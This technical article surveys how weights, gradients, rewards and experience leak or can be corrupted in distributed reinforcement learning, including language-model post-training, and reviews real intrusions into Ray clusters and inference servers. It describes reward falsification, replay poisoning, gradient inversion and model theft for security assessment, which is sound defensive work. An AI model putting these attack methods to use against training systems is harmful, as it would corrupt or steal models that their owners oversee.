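# How weights, rewards, gradients and states leak in distributed deep reinforcement learning

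## What the machines in distributed reinforcement learning send each other

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number that scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring choices more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have used the method to play video games and steer robots, and AI developers now use it to improve language models' mathematics and programming.

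Deep reinforcement learning needs a lot of practice. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and Distributed Computing* that one early system trained on 50 million frames of a single Atari game, or about 38 days of play. Engineers therefore spread the work over many machines. Some run the network and collect experience, others use that experience to update it, and the two groups have to keep exchanging what they produce. A message between them may contain a robot's camera image, a language model's response, or the numbers that make up the network.

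Those messages create two risks. One is *leakage*, in which the recipient of a message, or someone eavesdropping on the link, works out where a robot has been or copies the trained network without permission. The other is *corruption*, in which someone changes what the network learns, for instance by sending false rewards. The two risks need different defences, because encrypting a link keeps outsiders from reading the messages but doesn't stop a participant from sending false data.

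### A robot in a corridor

As an example, suppose a delivery robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a charger in cell 4. The *state* is whatever the network receives as input at a given moment, which here is the cell number. A real robot's state would more likely be a camera frame or a laser scan of the building, so it matters who sees it. The *action* is left or right. The *reward* is 1 for arriving at the charger and 0 for any other move.

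The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule that turns a state into an action or a probability for each action. In cell 2, for example, the policy might choose right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. In deep reinforcement learning this rule is a neural network, and the *policy weights* are the numbers that define it.

A *transition* is one step of experience, written (s, a, r, s′) for state, action, reward and next state. If the robot moves right from cell 2 to cell 3, the transition is (2, right, 0, 3). A *trajectory* is a sequence of transitions in time order, so a direct trip from cell 1 to the charger gives (1, right, 0, 2), (2, right, 0, 3), (3, right, 1, 4).

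A reward now usually counts for more than the same reward later, so each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. A *value function* is a network's estimate of the total discounted future reward. V(s) estimates it from a state alone, and Q(s, a), the *Q-function*, estimates it from a state and a first action. With γ = 0.9 and sensible moves afterwards, going right is worth 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. Someone who obtains only those three numbers can tell which direction the charger is in.

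### The two updates

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. From each batch of experience, a machine computes a *gradient*, a list with one entry per weight that gives the direction and size of the change to make to that weight. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) describe both standard methods in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Q-learning trains the Q-function to agree with its own estimate one step later. It minimises the loss

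½ (Q(s, a) − y)², where y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. If the episode ends with this step, y is just r. Suppose the robot's network currently puts Q(2, right) at 0.5 and its best estimate for cell 3 is 1. The transition (2, right, 0, 3) then gives y = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a loss of ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. With y held fixed, the gradient is (Q(s, a) − y) ∇Q(s, a), where ∇Q(s, a) lists how strongly each weight affects the network's output. Here the first factor is −0.4. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so Q(2, right) goes up. Mnih and colleagues leave out the ½, which only doubles the gradient.

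The policy gradient changes the policy directly. Its update is

A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)

The first factor is the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average from state s. The second is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more likely in state s. Suppose the value network estimates the value of cell 2 as 0.6, and the robot goes right twice and reaches the charger. If the discounted reward from cell 2 is 0.9, the estimated advantage is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the update makes "right" more probable there. A negative advantage would make it less probable.

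Each of the two gradients is a list of numbers that depends on the state and the action, multiplied by a single number computed partly from the reward. Every entry in the result is calculated from the robot's record, so gradients may leak information about the record even though they do not contain it directly.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A trajectory is a prompt with the response generated to it, and practitioners call it a *rollout*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) a program checks the final answer, and the reward depends on whether the answer passes. Many developers then compute the advantage by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It does away with the value network, which for a language model is typically about as large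 as the policy itself. Instead it samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token of response i gets the same advantage. If one of four responses is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards contribute no gradient.

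*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives extra weight to questions that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong. In a group of eight responses, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65, while each of four correct answers gets exactly 1. Each advantage also depends on every reward in the group, so an attacker who changes one reward shifts every response's advantage.

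### Designs that send gradients

Liu and colleagues divide the system into four parts. An *actor*, or *rollout worker*, runs the policy and collects trajectories. A *learner* turns experience into weight updates. A *parameter server* holds the current weights, and a *replay buffer* stores past transitions from which the learner draws batches. Few designs keep all four separate. In diagrams, "actor" can also mean the policy network, as opposed to the "critic" that estimates values, so "actor weights" usually means policy weights.

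*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) introduced Gorila, the first massively distributed system for deep reinforcement learning, built at Google DeepMind. Each actor fetches the current weights from the parameter server, plays its own copy of the game and stores the transitions in a replay buffer. A learner draws a batch from the buffer, computes the Q-learning gradient and sends it to the parameter server, which applies it and sends out the new weights.

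Whether Gorila sends experience over the network depends on where it keeps its replay buffer. In the "bundled" mode, which the team ran on 49 Atari games, each of 100 actors had its own buffer and learner, and each bundle sent out only gradients and received only weights. With a global replay buffer, transitions also cross the network, so knowing that a system uses Gorila is not enough to tell what it exposes.

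Each learner in Gorila tracked the mean and standard deviation of its own loss and discarded any gradient whose loss was several standard deviations above the mean. Nair and colleagues added this filter for stability on a busy cluster. It would not stop a malicious learner, because each learner checks its own gradients before sending them.

A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which performed best among the methods that Mnih and colleagues tested, uses the policy gradient and has no replay buffer. Each worker copies the shared weights, acts for a limited number of steps, computes a gradient from them and applies it to the shared weights without waiting for the other workers. In the original, the workers were threads on a single machine, so nothing crossed a network and there was no overhead from sending gradients and weights. Later versions put the workers on separate machines, and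 each worker sends its gradient to a central parameter server. That gradient comes from a short, recent stretch of one worker's experience, whereas a Gorila gradient mixes transitions from different times.

### Designs that send experience

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) moved the gradient calculation from the workers to a central learner. An IMPALA actor fetches the latest weights, runs the policy for a fixed number of steps and sends the whole trajectory to the learner through a queue. The message contains the states, actions and rewards, the probabilities that the actor's policy gave to the actions at each step, and the starting contents of the network's short-term memory. The learner computes the gradients from batches of these trajectories. If there are several learners, they synchronise their updates only with one another.

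Actors report the probabilities of their actions because the learner's policy π may be several updates ahead of the policy μ that produced a trajectory by the time the learner processes it. A correction called V-trace accounts for this difference by weighting each step by the ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s), up to a cap. The learner takes μ(a|s) from the actor's report, so an actor can corrupt training by understating it, which gives the actor's experience more influence, up to the cap.

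*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes Ape-X, which puts a shared replay buffer between the actors and the learner. The actors give each transition a priority, roughly how far the network's estimate was off, and send transitions and priorities to the buffer in batches. The learner draws high-priority transitions more often, updates the weights, and sends recalculated priorities back to the buffer. The actors copy the new weights periodically, every 400 frames (about 2.8 seconds) in the Atari runs. An actor that inflated its priorities would get its transitions drawn sooner, at least until the learner recalculated them.

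In those runs, 360 actors produced about 12,500 transitions a second and the buffer held about two million. An intruder who copied the buffer would get everything the actors had seen and done in the last two to three minutes. Horgan and colleagues also see a practical advantage in sending experience, because it goes out of date more slowly than gradients do. Delays therefore matter less, and the actors can even run in a different data centre from the learner. If they do, raw experience travels over a longer link. The system compressed its images as PNGs, but this doesn't protect them because standard software can decode the format.

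*SEED RL* (Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues, 2019) centralises the most work. The network never leaves the learner, and an actor does little more than run the environment. At every step the actor sends the observation, the reward and an end-of-episode flag, and the learner sends back an action. The learner assembles the trajectories itself. *Massively Scaling Reinforcement Learning with SEED RL* (Espeholt, 2020) reports up to a million such queries a second on a single machine.

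The design avoids running neural networks on the actors' ordinary processors, which run them inefficiently. It also saves bandwidth. For an IMPALA-like system handling 100,000 image observations a second with a 30-megabyte network, Espeholt and colleagues calculated a total traffic of 148 gigabytes a second, of which the observations took only 2. Keeping the weights on the learner removes nearly all of this traffic. It also leaves no copy of the policy on the actor machines for an intruder to steal. An intruder on one of them can still watch the environment live, send observations to the learner and read the policy's actions in reply.

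### Federated training

All these systems are designed for machines that one organisation owns. Federated reinforcement learning is for participants who want a common policy but will not hand over their experience. *Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses cars as its main example. Every car brakes, accelerates and steers, but no car drives on every road, and owners may not want to share their driving data. In each round, a coordinator sends out the current weights. Each car trains them further on its own transitions, encrypts the result and sends it back. The coordinator combines the versions, commonly with an average that gives participants with more data more influence, and returns the combined weights.

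Some federated systems send gradients and others send weights, but the weights can reveal the gradient. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a participant's weights are w′ = w − ηg, where w is the set of weights it received and g is its gradient. The coordinator knows w and usually η, so it can compute g exactly as (w − w′)/η. After many local steps, subtracting the weights gives only the combined effect of those steps. Encrypting contributions in transit protects them from eavesdroppers, but a coordinator that decrypts each one before averaging still sees it.

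Qi and colleagues describe federated learning as passing on experience through parameters "that do not involve privacy", an assumption that an assessor has to test. Their survey also lists IMPALA and Ape-X, along with A3C and Gorila, as designs in which a coordinator updates the model when it receives an agent's gradient. But the IMPALA and Ape-X papers describe actors that send experience, so anyone relying on the survey would look for gradient leaks on a link that carries the raw experience.

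In the vertical form, participants see different parts of the same environment. The survey gives the example of a small electricity grid shared by households, a power company and a solar operator. They send encrypted intermediate results from their local neural networks to a shared model, which returns weights or gradients. Researchers have studied this form much less.

### Language models

The actor-learner split has returned on a larger scale with language models. *DORA* (2026) divides a training step into rollout, preparation of experience (which includes computing the rewards), and the model update. If all workers wait for the longest response, most of the hardware sits idle. In the asynchronous arrangement that *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes, rollout workers keep generating with their local version of the policy while the learner updates and publishes the weights.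 DORA limits the resulting lag by keeping the learner at most K versions ahead of the policy that produced a trajectory.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes these messages in detail for a model of about 250 billion parameters. When the trainer has new weights, it broadcasts them to the rollout machines, which pause mid-response, load the weights, recompute their stored intermediate results and continue. A single response can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The rollout machines send the trainer the token IDs and, for each token, the policy version and the log-probability at the time of generation. The token IDs are integers that anyone with the model's tokenizer can turn into text.

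The labels on each token also affect learning. The trainer drops a whole trajectory if too few of its tokens come from recent model versions, and it leaves out individual tokens whose probability has changed too much since generation. Someone who altered the version numbers could make the trainer discard a good response without changing its text.

Rewards and weights may travel by separate routes. In *RLAX* (2025), a controller forwards each rollout to a separate verification service, which has code-execution environments for different programming languages. More machines therefore see each response, and an attacker could falsify the reward without changing the rest of the data. *Laminar* (2025) passes new weights through a relay process on each rollout machine, which keeps a copy in ordinary memory. Each added machine therefore gives an attacker another place to steal the model. The machines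 may also have different owners. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on rollouts from outside contributors' own hardware.

### Which message crosses which link

Nearly every message can be leaked or corrupted. *SoK* (Supeksala, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2025), a review of distributed learning, lists policy weights, gradients, rewards, state-action pairs and replay data as targets. It names attacks that leak information, such as reconstructing data from gradients and drawing inferences from state-action pairs, and attacks that corrupt it, such as manipulating rewards and poisoning replay data. An attacker can also copy the weights sent to an actor, or replace them so that the actor collects the wrong experience.

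Where a system computes the gradient determines what its machines send each other, so that is the first thing to find out about it. If the machines that hold the experience also compute the gradient, they send out gradients or weights. If a central learner computes it, they have to send the experience itself, and gradients pass only between the learner's own processors.

| Design | Sent by the machines that gather experience | Sent back to them | Where the gradient calculation happens |
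|---|---|---|---|
| Gorila, bundled | Gradients | Weights | Beside each actor |
| Gorila, global replay buffer | Transitions | Weights | Learners, which send gradients to the parameter server |
| A3C, distributed versions | Gradients | Weights | Each worker |
| IMPALA | Trajectories, with action probabilities and initial memory state | Weights | Central learner |
| Ape-X | Transitions with priorities | Weights | Central learner, which also sends new priorities to the buffer |
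| SEED RL | Observations, rewards and end-of-episode flags, at every step | Actions | Central learner |
| Federated, horizontal (the cars) | Weights or gradients | Combined weights | Each participant |
| Federated, vertical (the electricity grid) | Intermediate results | Weights or gradients | Shared model, then each participant |
| Asynchronous language-model training | Rollouts as token IDs, often with log-probabilities and policy versions | Weights and prompts | Central learner; rewards may come from a separate verifier |

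## Listing the exposed components and who can reach them

An assessment starts with an inventory of everything the machines send each other. For each message, the assessor records what it contains, which machines send and receive it, who else can read it and who can change it. Reading and changing need separate columns because the same people may not be able to do both. For example, if a machine signs its messages without encrypting them, anyone on the network can read them but nobody can alter one unnoticed.

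Stored data belongs in the inventory too. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023), who surveyed security and privacy in reinforcement learning, warn about medical systems that transmit patients' readings as plain text and about attacks on network links. They also point to the cloud services that store the data and run the training, which an inventory of only network messages would leave out.

### An example with three warehouses

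Suppose three warehouses want a common navigation policy for their robots but won't share their experience. Each robot's state consists of 11 numbers: eight distances from a laser scanner, the distance and direction to its destination, and its speed. It has 3 actions, which are to go forward, turn left or turn right. A Q-network with two hidden layers of 256 units estimates the value of each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest value. Every unit has one weight per input and one extra constant, so the network contains

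- 11 × 256 + 256 = 3,072 weights in the first hidden layer
- 256 × 256 + 256 = 65,792 in the second
- 256 × 3 + 3 = 771 in the output layer

or 69,635 in all. At four bytes each they take up about 279 kB, and so does a gradient.

A transition (s, a, r, s′) has 11 + 1 + 1 + 11 = 24 numbers, or 96 bytes. A gradient from a single transition has about 2,900 numbers for each of these unknowns. If a site averages the gradients of 64 transitions, there are still about 45 numbers per unknown, and the 64 transitions would take up only 6 kB. *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that an update can't contain more information than the data behind it, but the update in this example is easily large enough to hold all of that data.

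Size alone doesn't show that an attacker could reconstruct data from a gradient, which is called gradient inversion. In Q-learning, the reward and the next state, which make up 12 of the 24 unknowns, affect the gradient only through the single number y, so an attacker with only the gradient can't tell a high reward from a promising next state.

Training runs in the same rounds as for the federated cars, except that each site returns a gradient, along with the number of transitions behind it. The coordinator uses that number to decide how much influence the site gets in the average. The inventory might look like this:

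| Item | Contents | Sender and receiver | Who else can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 24 numbers per transition | Robot to its site's computer, which stores it | Anyone with access to the site's network or replay buffer | The site, or anyone who tampers with the sensors or the reward program |
| Current weights | 69,635 numbers | Coordinator to all sites | Anyone on the link, if it is unencrypted | The coordinator |
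| Gradient | 69,635 numbers | Site to coordinator | Anyone on the link, if it is unencrypted | The site before sending, the coordinator afterwards |
| Transition count | 1 number | Site to coordinator | Anyone on the link, if it is unencrypted | The site before sending, the coordinator afterwards |
| Finished policy | 69,635 numbers, or only the actions it chooses | Coordinator to customers | Anyone who gets hold of a customer's robot | The coordinator, or whoever runs the download server |

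The transition count is easy to overlook. If three sites each report 10,000 transitions, each has a third of the influence. If one site claims 80,000 instead, its share rises to 80%, and the coordinator can't check the claim because it never sees the transitions.

The sender's identity is also exposed. Ma and colleagues note that a server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so participants could send them through an anonymising network such as Tor. This would help less here than in a system with thousands of participants, because there are only three possible senders.

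### Five attacker positions

The last two columns depend on where the attacker is. An *outside eavesdropper* can access a link but none of the machines. If the warehouses use TLS, the protocol that secures websites, the eavesdropper can't read the gradients but can still see the size and timing of messages. TLS also lets the receiver detect messages altered in transit.

A *curious server* follows the agreed procedure but studies what it receives. In the example, this is the coordinator, which receives each site's gradient separately and knows the weights the site used to calculate it. TLS doesn't protect against this attacker because the coordinator is the intended recipient. The attack is easier in IMPALA or SEED RL, where the learner receives the experience directly.

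A *malicious server* departs from the procedure. It can leave out a site's gradient, return a false average, or send one site different weights from the others. A gradient depends on the weights as well as the data, so a server that chooses the weights has some control over what the gradient reveals. An assessor who assumes that the server is merely curious should record in the inventory what would stop it from doing more. For instance, the sites could compare the weights they received.

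A *malicious participant*, here one of the warehouses, can send a false gradient or a false count. It also learns something about the others. Suppose the three sites report equal counts and the coordinator takes one plain gradient step with a known learning rate. Site A can then work out the average gradient ḡ from the change in the weights, and subtract its own contribution:

3ḡ − g_A = g_B + g_C

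This leaves the sum of the other two sites' gradients. If A and B cooperate, they can calculate C's gradient exactly, even though the coordinator never sent it to them.

The *user of the finished policy* sees none of the training messages, and their access to the policy depends on how the owner delivers it. Users whose robots store the weights can copy them and run the network offline as often as needed, while those who can only submit states and read the resulting actions have to study the policy one query at a time.

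One organisation may hold several of these positions. Each warehouse is a participant during training and a user afterwards, and a cloud company that hosts the coordinator may be able to act as the server. The outside contributors who generated rollouts for INTELLECT-2 needed a copy of the policy, so they had its weights before training finished.

### A published checklist

An assessor can look for gaps in the inventory by comparing it with a published list. *Private Knowledge Sharing in Distributed Learning* (Supeksala, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists more than twenty "knowledge components" that machines share in various kinds of distributed learning and groups them into four categories. Supeksala and colleagues kept these categories in their 2025 review, *SoK*, published in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*.

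| Category | Components | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Update information | Gradients, weights, batch size, object size | Gradients, weights, transition counts |
| Output information | Logits (raw output scores), outputs of layers or of parts of a divided network | The three action values, if a site sends them |
| Parameter information | Parameter distribution, aggregation parameters, skewness factors, tangents of the data manifold, partitioning points, control parameters | The rule for averaging the gradients |
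| Reinforcement-action information | Cell state, memory, mean and variance of a latent distribution, policy gradients, rewards | Rewards |

The comparison adds batch size to the warehouse inventory. The transition count reveals it, so anyone who reads the count knows how many records the gradient combines. That number would be useful to an attacker trying to reconstruct those records.

The fourth category is less helpful. It includes policy gradients, but other gradients are listed under update information, so the same message can belong in both categories. It also includes cell state, which is the short-term memory of a recurrent network, and the latent mean and variance from autoencoders, which are networks that compress data. Elsewhere in the 2025 review, the authors treat these as components of supervised and unsupervised learning. The category omits states and actions, the most sensitive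 part of a robot's experience.

Other surveys divide the subject differently. Ma and colleagues use four levels, based on whether participants share data, models, extracted knowledge or only results. These levels make it quick to classify a whole system. Ape-X, for example, would be at the data level. Lei and colleagues sort attacks by whether they target the state, action, environment or reward. In their example of a self-driving car, an attacker could make the car turn right when it should go straight, insert a false car into what it perceives, or change a reward from +1 to −1. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division into state, action, reward and model.

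For the warehouses, these divisions suggest splitting the "experience" row into state, action and reward. The laser scanner supplies the state, the policy picks the action, and a separate program may compute the reward. Someone who can tamper with one of these components can't necessarily reach the others.

### Checking the table of eight components

Supeksala and colleagues also give a table for distributed deep reinforcement learning. In the 2025 version, they rate eight components against nine attacks and three defences. They link each component to designs, which they name or identify by citing the paper that introduced them. Distributed PPO is a policy-gradient method in which many workers collect experience at once, and DQN is the Q-learning algorithm that Gorila spreads over many machines. The last column below compares their table with the designs' own papers.

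| Component | Designs attached to it | What those designs do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | IMPALA, Gorila | Both send weights to their actors |
| Reward memory | Distributed PPO, Gorila | Gorila sends rewards over the network only with a global replay buffer |
| Gradients | Ape-X, A3C | Distributed A3C workers send gradients, but Ape-X actors send transitions |
| State-action pairs | Distributed PPO, Ape-X | Ape-X actors send them as part of transitions |
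| Aggregated gradients | IMPALA, Ape-X | IMPALA's learners combine updates among themselves; Ape-X actors send no gradients to combine |
| Replay buffer data | Gorila, IMPALA | Gorila can use a global buffer; IMPALA actors send trajectories through a queue |
| Policy components | IMPALA, SEED RL | IMPALA sends weights to actors, but SEED RL keeps them on the learner |
| Experience data | Ape-X, A3C, DQN | Ape-X actors send experience, but A3C workers keep theirs |

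The list of components is reasonable, and all eight occur in some distributed system, but the ratings are less well supported. They run from "critically exposed" to "mostly resistant", and the authors base them on whether an attacker can exploit the component directly, how hard it is to obtain or reverse-engineer, and how likely an attack is to succeed according to earlier studies. The authors describe this as a qualitative scale and an interpretive analysis. They ran no attacks to produce the ratings and give no rule for combining the three considerations. A rating of "critically exposed" is therefore a reason to test a component early, but it doesn't measure how often an attack on it would succeed.

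The ratings also don't distinguish between attacker positions. Supeksala and colleagues assume that the communication between machines is open to attack, but the risk to the warehouses' gradients depends heavily on whether the attacker is listening on a TLS link or running the coordinator. Supeksala and colleagues didn't rate decentralised language models because there was little experimental evidence and no standard threat model.

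Supeksala and colleagues cite a paper in each of the six rows of the 2024 version of the table. They cite IMPALA for gradient leakage, although they explain in the survey's text that IMPALA's actors produce trajectories "instead of calculating gradients". They cite Ape-X for gradient disaggregation, the separation of combined gradients into individual ones, but Ape-X's actors send transitions, not gradients. Qi and colleagues' survey of federated reinforcement learning contains the same confusion.

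### Where the attacks come from

The papers cited in the 2024 table introduce training systems, so other sources are needed to establish whether anyone has carried out the attacks. The table's wording offers some clues about where the attacks came from.

One row covers the risk that small perturbations fool deep policies and that the value function can help an attacker choose when to inject them. This closely matches *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017). Kos and Song took an agent that had learned the Atari game Pong with A3C and made small, calculated changes to the frames it saw. They found that altering only the frames to which the value function assigned a value above 1.4 was more efficient than altering every frame. Supeksala and colleagues file the attack under "policy weights" and "perturb weights", but it changes the policy's input, not its weights.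 The attack is still a reason to list the value network separately in the inventory. Where the policy can run without it, as in A3C, the owner needn't give users something that helps them time an attack.

For Gorila, the 2024 table lists an attacker who "performs the constant attack based on the estimated upper bounds". The same words appear in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019), which the survey doesn't cite. Liu and Shroff falsified the rewards of a simulated bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses among a few options and has no states, so their experiments didn't involve a deep network or multiple machines.

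The term "gradient disaggregation" probably comes from a 2021 federated learning paper by Maximilian Lam and colleagues, which neither version cites. Another row describes an attacker position, between the agent and its environment, where the attacker watches the states, actions and rewards. The paper cited beside it introduced distributed PPO.

In their 2025 review, Supeksala and colleagues list sources for the attacks in a separate table, which makes checking easier. For gradient leakage and disaggregation, they cite gradient inversion papers whose titles don't mention reinforcement learning. For memory corruption, they cite a study of performance bugs in deep-learning software. Their sources for reward manipulation include an earlier paper by Behzadan and Munir, but according to *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), that attack perturbed the agent's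 observations. In the main text, they cite the A3C paper for replay buffer poisoning, although A3C has no replay buffer.

Among the attacks traced here to an experiment, only Kos and Song's involved a policy trained with a method from the distributed family, and they altered game frames rather than data sent between training machines. An attack shown elsewhere may still work on a distributed system, since a gradient is calculated in much the same way whatever the task, but the assessor should record the difference in an extra column of the inventory. Beside a possible attack on the warehouses' rewards, the assessor might write "simulated bandit, single learner", and beside an attack on the robots' sensor readings, "Atari Pong, altered frames".

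## Checking whether the cluster software is open to intruders

Every distributed training system needs software that starts programs on the machines and carries messages between them. An intruder who controls that software can read data directly instead of inferring it from gradients. On IMPALA's learner, they could read the trajectories, rewards and weights from memory. On a warehouse's own computer, they could copy the robots' transitions before the site calculates a gradient, or change the rewards. An assessor should therefore rule out this kind of access before testing what the learning algorithm leaks.

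Protections against subtler attacks run on the same machines. Even if a site adds random noise to its gradient to hide individual transitions, an intruder on its computer can read the gradient before the noise is added and before TLS encrypts it. Trusted hardware, which shields a program's memory from other software on the machine, offers some protection, but most defences depend on the intruder not already being there.

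### Ray and its disputed flaw

The company Anyscale maintains Ray, an open-source framework that runs Python programs across a group of machines, or *cluster*. Ray's *Releases* include modules for reinforcement learning. A web dashboard shows what the cluster is doing, and an interface called the Jobs API accepts programs to run on it. According to Ray's *Security* documentation, anyone who can reach these services can run any code on the cluster.

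In November 2023 this was added to the CVE list, a public list of software flaws. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how a remote attacker could run code by submitting a job. Ray could not check who had sent the job.

Researchers reported five flaws in Ray at about the same time. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the entry for the fifth. In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company argued that the fifth wasn't a bug, because Ray is meant to run submitted code, and that users had to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. Anyscale had chosen not to add a login because users might trust it too much and neglect their networks, but it now promised one as an extra layer of security.

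The argument works for a cluster on an isolated network, but many clusters weren't on one. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*, a report from March 2024, found that even Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, encouraged users to make the dashboard available on every network interface. Many security scanners also gave no warning, because they skip disputed vulnerability entries. The dispute matters little to an assessor, because anyone who can reach the open interface can take over the cluster, whether or not it counts as a flaw.

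### What the attackers did

Oligo, which sells security software, found hundreds of compromised clusters. The earliest sign of an attack dated from 5 September 2023, more than two months before the CVE entry appeared. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targeted sectors.

The attackers installed programs that used the clusters' graphics processors (GPUs) to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole password hashes and opened connections that let them keep sending commands. The machines held database passwords, private keys and access tokens for outside services. Some tokens would have let an attacker replace an organisation's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Oligo warned that intruders could steal models or tamper with training, but it didn't document a case of either.

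*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports a second campaign by different attackers, who used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster. Compromised clusters then searched for more victims. The attackers took database credentials, and one machine they reached had access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* (2026) lists code and models among the things mined from compromised systems, but Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the archive as exposed and say that attackers *could* have stolen models.

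They also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The count includes servers whether or not they had been compromised, and some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers.

In April 2026, researchers found another program that spreads through exposed services, including Ray. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes how the program submits a job to collect credentials and install itself. Unlike the earlier attackers' tools, it doesn't mine cryptocurrency. It looks for Ray on the internal networks of organisations it has already entered, so a cluster hidden from the internet can still be a target.

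These reports show that attackers find and take over clusters running software also used for reinforcement learning, though none names a reinforcement learning workload. An intruder on a training cluster would have the same access, but the reports don't show anyone using it to steal a policy or falsify rewards.

### What has changed since

Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, added the promised login. With it on, Ray rejects requests without a secret token that all machines and users share. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) described the feature as "opt-out", but it was off by default. Someone obtained a new CVE number for this default. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE programme later ruled that the default wasn't a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model and that the new entry conflicted with the 2023 one.

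Ray is turning on token authentication by default in stages. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns tokens on for local clusters, but if a user starts a cluster's main machine by hand and no token exists, Ray only logs a warning and runs without authentication. From version 2.61, according to Ray's development documentation, tokens are on for every cluster unless the operator disables them. The assessor therefore has to check the setting as well as the version number to establish that a cluster has authentication.

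Version 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, a flaw that affected developers running Ray on their own computers. Ray tried to block requests from web pages by checking how the browser identified itself, but in Firefox and Safari a page could change that information. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that attackers could combine this with a trick that made the browser treat their site and the local Ray service as the same site. A malicious page could then run commands on the computer of a developer who visited it.

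The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed in August 2026 that attackers were using this flaw and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. A firewall that blocks incoming connections wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the developer's own browser made the request.

### Messages that run code on the receiver

The other recurring fault is in how machines decode messages. A Python program has to turn an object, such as a list of trajectories, into bytes before sending it (*serialisation*), and the receiver then rebuilds the object. Python's standard tool for this, pickle, can store almost any object because the bytes include instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call functions, so someone who writes a malicious pickle can run code on any machine that loads it.

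If the warehouses send their gradients as pickles, a malicious site could send one that takes over the coordinator, and would then see the other sites' gradients as they arrive. TLS wouldn't prevent this, because the message would come from a genuine participant. If the sites send 69,635 plain four-byte numbers instead, the coordinator can check the message's length and read it without running any code from it, though the numbers might still be false.

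Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reported this fault in several inference servers, programs that generate a language model's responses. Developers use servers such as vLLM and SGLang for rollouts as well as for answering customers. The affected servers received pickles through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without checking who sent them. Oligo found the fault first in Meta's Llama Stack and then in other projects, where it had spread partly because developers copied code. For example, the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

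| Software | Flaw | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the fault the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
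| SGLang | No CVE listed by Oligo | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research project) | No CVE listed by Oligo | No fix |

These fixes give different levels of protection. Replacing pickle removes the fault. A secret key keeps out strangers, but not an intruder on a worker that holds the key. With vLLM, the assessor needs to find out which engine is running. Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw to deal with first. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

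In 2026, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two more pickle faults in SGLang's server and a third in a script that replays saved requests. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three. CERT/CC later described another fault in a backup feature for models split across machines. Attackers could reach it only if the operator had turned the feature on.

Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server and found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but it didn't report anyone using this fault in a real attack. All its cases involve inference software, not reinforcement learning libraries. The risk to a training system depends on whether its rollout machines use an affected version and who can send them messages.

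### Five checks, in order

The assessor lists every port on which the cluster's machines accept connections and tests who can reach each one. A service listening on the address 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all of a machine's network interfaces, which may include a public one. Ray's dashboard normally uses port 8265.

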